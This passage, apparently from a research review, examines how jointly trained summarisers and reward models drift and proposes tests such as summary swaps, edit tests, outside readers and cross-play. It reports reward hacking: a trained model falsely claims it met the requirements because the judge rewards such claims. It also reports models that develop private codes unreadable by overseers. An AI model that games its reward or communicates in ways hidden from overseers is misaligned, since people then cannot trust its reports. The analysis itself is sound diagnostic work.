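|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM (imitation only) | 63.9 | 22.8 | 32.2 |
| Rubric-ARM (alternating training) | 66.3 | 23.6 | 34.9 |
| ReVeR (imitation only) | 68.1 | 32.1 | 46.3 |
| ReVeR after reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 27.0 | 38.1 |

Reinforcement learning made ReVeR's judgements slightly more accurate but its rubrics clearly less like the experts'. This happened because a rubric gets no reward if the two responses tie. A strict rule such as "write entirely in Spanish" produces a tie when both responses obey it, while a graded principle such as "is accurate" nearly always separates them. The generator therefore wrote fewer strict rules and more general principles. On prompts with exact instructions, the share of strict rules fell from 66% to 53%. The rules it dropped were often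 real requirements that happened not to distinguish the two responses being compared.

User summaries could change in the same way. Suppose a user insists on answers in Spanish, and every response in their training data is in Spanish. Mentioning the language would never improve a prediction, so training would not teach the summariser to include it. The summary would be good enough for choosing between those responses, but not for instructing a new chatbot on how to talk to this user.

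Higher accuracy doesn't always come with lower fidelity, however. Rubric-ARM, which trains in a loop, matches the experts slightly better than Rubric-RM. Its recall on chat prompts was lower (25.3, against 28.9 for Rubric-RM), so it covered fewer of the experts' criteria, but more of what it wrote was relevant. Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM both started from criteria that a teacher had written by comparing good and bad responses, so they may have had less fidelity to lose.

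Accuracy also doesn't guarantee usefulness for training a chatbot. ReVeR used Rubric-ARM's judgements as the reward for training another model. After training, 56 of that model's 541 responses on an instruction-following test explicitly claimed to have met the requirements, compared with one before training. Its score on the test fell from 77.0 to 73.8, even though its ratings on a general chat benchmark rose by nine points. The judge had evidently rewarded the claims without checking them.

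### What each remedy fixes

**KL penalties** protect grammar better than meaning, because they add up over tokens and changing the meaning may take only one. If the original summariser would have written "dogs" for a cat lover 1% of the time, then at the higher of PLUS's two settings, 0.01, the penalty for always writing "dogs" is 0.01 × log(100), or about 0.05. The penalty for a garbled 60-token summary, with every token that unlikely, would be 2.8. A perfect prediction in the cats and dogs example is worth only 0.69, so the penalty would rule out the garbled summary but not the swapped word. At PLUS's lower setting, 0.001, the penalty for the garbled summary would be only 0.28, which is too small to rule it out.

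POPI also has a KL penalty. Chen and colleagues checked whether its summaries were still made of English words and found that 99.8% of the tokens were among the 50,000 most common, with no strings of random letters. This is good evidence against structural drift, but a summary with "dogs" in place of "cats" would pass the same check. In the translation game, Lu and colleagues tried a penalty for moving away from a language model trained on English captions. Both task performance and the English were worse with the penalty than without it. They attribute this to a part of the penalty that encourages random variation. Removing that part helped, but the English still drifted more than with SIL.

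**Format rewards**, like the one that proved important for Rubric-ARM's judge, do even less to preserve ordinary meaning, because a false statement in the right format still receives the full reward.

**A frozen outside reader** ties the words to the meaning they have for that reader. PLUS could keep training its reward model and take only part of the summariser's reward from the frozen reader. In the earlier example, the frozen reader's reward is 2.2 higher with the ordinary word than with the swapped one. If this reader supplied 10% of the total reward, its share would favour the ordinary word by 0.22, over four times the effect of the KL penalty.

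The outside reader has to be part of training from the start. Once the reward model has learned the swapped code and gives it 95% confidence, the summariser loses far more reward by returning to ordinary words than it gains from the outside reader. Returning would raise its total reward only if the outside reader supplied more than about 57% of that reward. This is another case of interlocking, because the code works well only for the summariser and the reward model.

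Freezing the reader in the first stage may reduce accuracy, because the summariser isn't rewarded for including information that only a trained reader could use. On AlignX, a set of forum discussions, the full version of POPI was 71.1% accurate in the test that mixed all kinds of user information, while a generator trained on the unedited history reached 74.6%. Chen and colleagues think the frozen first stage is partly responsible for the gap. But in their direct comparison on science explanations, the frozen stage did not reduce accuracy.

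Using **several reader models** makes a private code harder to sustain, because the code would have to work for all of them. Lu and colleagues mention earlier work that used a population of agents for this purpose. The readers need to differ, since models trained on similar data may misread a summary in the same way. Scoring a short summary with three or four models takes little compute compared with training them, so this seems well worth trying with PLUS, though neither PLUS nor POPI has tested it.

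**Periodic re-imitation**, as in SIL, keeps the language regular with little loss in task performance. For PLUS, this would involve training a student summariser on the current summariser's output every few dozen rounds. It is best combined with an outside reader, because it would not detect a consistent change of meaning.

None of these methods checks whether a summary is true of the user. An outside reader would accept "prefers detailed answers" for someone who dislikes them if the statement led to good predictions on the training pairs. Only the user, or a record of what the user has said, can show that the statement is false.

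### Letting users read and edit their summaries

Nam et al. suggest showing people their summaries and letting them correct or delete parts, though they haven't tested this. Chen et al. and Liu et al. make similar proposals. Editing could also help users protect their privacy by letting them remove details before a summary goes to an outside company's model.

Users can see from a summary what the system has written about them, but not how the reward model uses it. In the extreme case of a swapped code, a cat lover would see "prefers dogs" and change it to "prefers cats", and the reward model would start giving higher scores to responses about dogs. Correcting the summary would therefore make the system work worse for that user. With pragmatic drift, the user would see nothing to correct.

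Even without drift, an edited summary is unlike the texts the reward model learned from, which all came from the summariser and tend to use the same few phrases. The results with new animals in Pets give some reason for optimism, but it is unclear how a small reward model would respond if a user wrote "don't lecture me" or "I'm a nurse, so skip the basics".

For now, it is probably safest to give an edited summary to a capable general-purpose model, which interprets the words roughly as the user meant them. If the trained reward model will also use the summary, developers should add statements written by users to its training data, paired with those users' actual choices. The reward model would then have to learn what people mean by their own descriptions, and the summariser would do better by using words the way those people do.

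## How can one tell that a loop is failing?

The summariser's average reward during training does not reliably show whether the loop is failing, because it is high whenever the reward model predicts users' choices well from the summaries. The summariser may be describing users accurately, but it may also be writing in a code that only this reward model can use, or including phrases that identify people in the training data, whose choices the reward model has memorised. Nam and colleagues plot this reward during training for Pets, UltraFeedback-P2 and PRISM, but such curves cannot distinguish between the three cases.

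A flat reward also has two possible causes. Either the summaries contain nothing useful or the reward model does not use them, and each fault needs a different repair.

### Signalling and listening

Researchers who study how artificial agents learn to communicate measure these two faults separately. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) defines positive signalling as a statistical relationship between an agent's messages and what it observes or does. Positive listening means that at least one message changes the receiver's behaviour compared with an empty message. Most of the existing measures reviewed in the paper tested only for signalling.

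Their experiment shows why that matters. They trained pairs of small networks on games in which the agents exchange messages and then each choose an action. A table of payoffs, redrawn at random every round, sets the rewards. One common measure of signalling, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) · log[p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m))]

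Speaker consistency is 0 if the message carries no information about the action, and it can reach 0.69 when there are two actions. In the two-action games it averaged 0.202, compared with about 0.001 for random messages, so the agents seemed to be signalling their moves. The researchers then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random one before delivery. Speaker consistency was still 0.198 and the average reward was 1.42 instead of 1.43, which showed that the messages had not mattered. They matched the actions only because both came from the same internal layers. When the researchers gave messages and actions separate networks, speaker consistency fell to 0.028.

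This mistake is even easier to make with a summariser, because a pretrained model can write a reasonable description of a user before joint training begins. Signalling therefore needs almost no joint training, and a sensible-looking summary is no evidence that the reward model uses it. Nam and colleagues print three PRISM summaries beside the users' own survey answers. That comparison tests only signalling, and tests it loosely, since two of the three users gave the maximum rating to at least five of the eight attributes.

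To measure listening, one has to change the message and hold everything else fixed. Lowe and colleagues' measure, the causal influence of communication, is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's action, calculated within a single game. It was within 2% of the value that means no influence in 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games.

The summary's influence has to be calculated within a single game because averaging predictions across games can hide it. Suppose that one summary describes a user who likes short answers and another a user who likes long ones. In the first pair of responses, A is the short one, and the reward model gives it a probability of 80% with the first summary and 20% with the second. In the next pair, A is the long one, and the probabilities are reversed. Within each pair, the choice of summary provides 0.28 bits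 of information about the prediction. Averaged over both pairs, A's probability is 50% with either summary, so the influence seems to be zero.

### Swapping summaries between users

The simplest listening test for a summariser and a reward model has three steps:

1. Measure the reward model's accuracy on a set of response pairs, giving it each user's own summary.
2. Give each user a summary written about someone else, and score the same pairs again.
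3. Compare the two results.

If accuracy doesn't change, either the reward model isn't using the summaries or the summaries have collapsed and are all much the same. If accuracy falls, the text contained something specific to that user that was helping.

Swapping in another summary is safer than deleting the summary, because the network still receives its usual kind of input. Lowe and colleagues warn that a neural network may fail when part of its usual input is missing, even if that part contained nothing useful.

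Another valid comparison is to train a second reward model without summaries. Nam and colleagues did this with their shared reward model, and PLUS's lead of 11 points on UltraFeedback-P2 is good evidence that its reward model uses the summaries there. But training a second model every few rounds is impractical for monitoring a run. Swapping summaries between users needs only one more pass of the reward model over the batch, so a developer could plot the average reward with the users' own summaries minus the average with swapped ones. If the ordinary reward rises while this difference stays near zero, the reward model is getting better only at predicting what everyone likes.

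The expected fall in accuracy depends on the mix of users. On Pets, half of all random swaps would be between users of the same type, such as two cat lovers, so a perfect pair of models would fall from 100% to 50%. With four equally common types, a quarter of the swaps would make no difference. If the types are known, it is better to swap summaries only between users of different types.

The loop would pass this test even if the summaries were written in a private code or the models had memorised users. The test also doesn't show how much of the summary matters, because a reward model that reacted to a single word in a 50-word summary would still do worse with swapped summaries. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) describes positive listening as a relatively weak demand and adds a stricter version that accounts for the listener's sensitivity.

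### Editing one preference

An edit test examines one statement in a summary at a time. For example, the summary "likes short answers backed by evidence" can be edited to say "long" instead of "short". A person would expect this edit to raise a longer response's score relative to a shorter one's. If two responses are equally long, the difference between their scores should barely change. Replacing "short" with "brief" should have very little effect on the difference for any pair.

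The developer makes many such edits and counts how often the scores move in the expected direction. A rate near 100% suggests that the words have kept their ordinary meaning. A rate around 50% means the reward model is ignoring the edited statements or reacting to them arbitrarily. A rate far below 50% suggests a reversed code, like the one in which "dogs" means "cats".

Detecting pragmatic drift, where the text is true but the reward model applies it wrongly, requires response pairs that separate the stated quality from its likely substitutes. For example, if the reward model may have learned to treat numbers as evidence, one response should contain good evidence without numbers, and the other should contain irrelevant numbers. This test takes the most work because someone has to write the pairs, but it doesn't need many. With 200 edits, a rate of 90% would be uncertain by about four percentage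 points.

### Giving the summaries to an outside reader

This test measures how much more accurate the frozen outside reader is with the summaries than without them. If the summaries help the trained reward model but not the outside reader, the summariser and reward model may have developed a private code. The GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 experiments with PLUS summaries were tests of this kind. The static reward models in the freezing experiment don't count as outside readers, because the summariser trained against them.

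Two controls make the result easier to interpret. One is to give the outside reader summaries swapped between users, which shows how much of the gain comes from general advice. The other is to give it a true description of each user. If it can't predict choices even from that, its failure with the summaries is weak evidence about how they are written.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

A reader can also predict well for reasons that have little to do with the text. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, studied models that answer a question and write an explanation of their answer. A second model, the simulator, reads the question and the explanation and predicts what the first model answered. The explainer is the writer here and the simulator is the reader. The simulator may succeed because the question makes the answer easy to guess, or because the explanation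 simply restates the answer. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) controls for both:

1. For each example, give the simulator 1 if it is right with the explanation and 0 if it is wrong, then subtract its score without the explanation. The result is 1, 0 or −1.
2. Divide the examples into two groups, according to whether the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. If it can, the explanation "leaks".
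3. Average the results within each group, and then take the plain average of the two groups.

In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 explanations leak. In the leaking group, explanations raise the simulator's accuracy from 90% to 98%. In the other group, they lower it from 80% to 50%. Overall accuracy rises from 89% to 93.2%, but LAS is (8 − 30) / 2 = −11.

Hase and colleagues found a similar real case on a task of judging how two sentences are logically related. With one method's explanations, the simulator was 93.72% accurate and LAS was −15.83, compared with 98.36% and +4.31 for explanations written by people. The low score came from the explanations that didn't leak, which tended to mislead the simulator. But LAS is a harsh measure, because a small group of examples can determine half the score. The non-leaking group also contains, by definition, only explanations that lead the simulator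 to the wrong answer when it sees the explanation alone.

PLUS has less need of the leakage adjustment, because its summariser never sees the pair of responses that the reward model will judge. A summariser that saw both could include the verdict in its summary. Hase and colleagues' method for measuring accuracy without an explanation is more useful for PLUS. They randomly left out either the question or the explanation while training the simulator, so a missing explanation was not unfamiliar at test time. If PLUS's reward model were trained without a summary on, say, a tenth of its examples, deleting the summary would become a fair test.

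The same paper includes an early training loop. Hase and colleagues trained the explainer and the simulator together, rewarding explanations that helped the simulator and penalising those that leaked:

reward = α · p(answer | question, explanation) − (1 − α) · p(answer | explanation)

Both models came from T5-Base, a small pretrained language model. With an approximate gradient passed back through the text, leakage fell from 86% to 75% in one setting, but only one of the four changes in LAS was statistically significant. Reinforcement learning was unstable. In one setting, the simulator's accuracy fell from 99.97% to 93.05%, LAS fell from 4.34 to −0.61, and the explanations' overlap with human ones halved. Someone who checked only the accuracy might still have thought training was going well.

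An outside model is also an imperfect substitute for a person. When three of the researchers took the simulator's place on 600 examples, they predicted human answers better than the models did but model answers less well, with an average difference of 12.83 points. Asking people whether a text looks good is no substitute either. Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations depended most on whether the explanation gave away the answer and had little to do with LAS. A better test would be to show people the summaries and ask them to predict the users' choices.

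*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) later extended the idea to counterfactuals by testing whether an explanation of one answer helps a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. A user summary must similarly support predictions about conversations unlike those in the user's history.

### Pairing models from different runs

Separate training runs should all preserve the ordinary meaning of words, but nothing makes them develop the same private code. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used this fact in a test called cross-play. They trained pairs of agents to play the card game Hanabi, then made agents from different runs play together. Out of a maximum score of 25, agents trained with a leading method averaged 23.97 with their own partners and 2.52 with partners from other runs. In one mismatch, an agent gave a colour hint to mean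 "discard your first card", and its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

For PLUS, let A(i, j) be the accuracy when the reward model from run j reads summaries from run i's summariser. The measure is then

gap = average of A(i, i) − average of A(i, j) over all pairings with i ≠ j

Three runs give three original pairings of summariser and reward model, and six mixed ones. Nam and colleagues trained their smaller models three times on Pets and UltraFeedback, so anyone with the saved weights could run this test without further training. They always paired models from the same family, so combining a Qwen summariser with a Llama reward model would make the test stricter.

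A large gap is a clear warning, but a small one doesn't prove that people would understand the messages. One agent averaged 20.99 with partners from other runs but 9.15 with human players. Another agent, which Hu and colleagues trained with randomly relabelled colours to discourage arbitrary conventions, averaged 15.75 with people. Shared misunderstandings are especially likely in PLUS because every run starts from the same pretrained models and uses the same data, so the models in every run could learn to treat "balanced" as "long".

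In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) asked whether runs that differ only in their random seed are varied enough for this test. They trained agents to play the cooperative game Yokai, using 11 versions of the code that produced competent players. Agents from different runs of the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, so changing the seed was enough. This result covers one game and one training method.

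Their practical advice should apply more widely. Developers should first discard runs that do badly even with their own partners, because poor mixed scores from those runs would reflect incompetence. They also need enough runs, because the scores tend to fall into distinct clusters. When calculating an interval, they should use each run in only one mixed pairing, since pairings that share a run aren't independent. Wolski and colleagues trained eight runs of each version, so three runs of PLUS would give only a rough estimate.

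### New users, variety and distance

Testing on new users distinguishes memorisation from a private code. The trained reward model can still apply a consistent code to a new user's summary, but a memorised phrase is useless for someone who wasn't in the training data. The fairest measure is the lead over a shared reward model, because new users may be easier or harder to predict than known ones. On PRISM, PLUS beat the shared model by about three points for known users but trailed it by about three for new ones.

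The summaries themselves provide further warnings. One is a loss of variety, but the total variety is a poor guide, and Lowe and colleagues point out that the entropy of messages shows neither signalling nor listening. A better measure compares two kinds of variety:

information about the user = variety across all summaries − variety among summaries of the same user

Suppose there are four equally common types of user. If each type gets its own standard sentence, the information is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If everyone gets the same sentence, the information is 0 − 0 = 0 bits. If the summariser picks one of the four sentences at random for each user, the information is 2 − 2 = 0 bits, although the output looks as varied as in the first case. Real summaries rarely repeat word for word, so a developer would have to group them by meaning or test whether a model can match each summary to the user history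 it came from. A low value is a warning, but a high value is evidence only that the summaries signal something about the user.

The KL distance from the original summariser measures how much the text has changed, not whether it has improved. Learning to write useful summaries also increases the distance, while swapping "cats" for "dogs" changes the meaning but adds very little. A rising distance is most suspicious when an outside reader's accuracy isn't rising with it. Average length is even easier to track, and plotting it would probably have revealed the problem early in POPI's alternating version, where nearly every summary seems to have reached the length limit.

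### A worked diagnosis

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests a summariser and reward model that were trained together on 2,000 response pairs from new users. The reward model is 69% accurate with each user's own summary and 58% accurate with another user's. An outside reader is 58% accurate with the users' own summaries and 68% accurate with a true description of each user. Without any summary, the reward model and the outside reader would both be 58% accurate.

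The fall from 69% to 58% shows that the reward model uses the text. The outside reader gains nothing from the same text, although it can do the task when the description is clear. The summaries therefore work for the model they were trained with but not for others. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because these users weren't in the training data. A sensible next step would be an edit test to find out which words have changed meaning.

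If the reward model scored 58% with the right summary instead of 69%, it would do no better than with the wrong one. The summary wouldn't help the outside reader either, so the diagnosis would change to collapse. If the reward model still scored 58% but the outside reader scored 67%, the summaries would be informative and the problem would be in the reward model.

| Own summary | Swapped summary | Outside reader | Likely state |
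|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 58 | 67 | Working, with summaries that others can use |
| 69 | 58 | 58 | Private code |
| 58 | 58 | 58 | Collapse |
| 58 | 58 | 67 | Informative summaries that the reward model ignores |

With 2,000 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about two points, so these differences are clear. With 300 pairs, the uncertainty is more than five points, and a weak effect like the one on PRISM would be hard to detect.

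### Which tests have developers reported?

Nam and colleagues have reported some of these tests for PLUS, but several of the cheapest are missing:

| Test | Main failure it detects | Reported for PLUS? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained without summaries | Summaries that add nothing | Yes |
| Swapped summaries | Collapse | No |
| Edited statements | Changed meanings | No, though the paper suggests letting users edit |
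| Outside reader | Private code | Yes, on PRISM, without swapped summaries as a control |
| Models from different runs | Code specific to one run | No |
| New users | Memorisation | Yes, on PRISM |
| Variety and KL distance during training | Collapse and drift | No |

Chen and colleagues reported the outside-reader test for POPI, including for its alternating version. Hase and colleagues reported accuracy without the explanation and ran two studies with human readers, but neither study included explanations from joint training. So it is still unclear how well people can predict a reader's behaviour from a text that the reader helped to shape.
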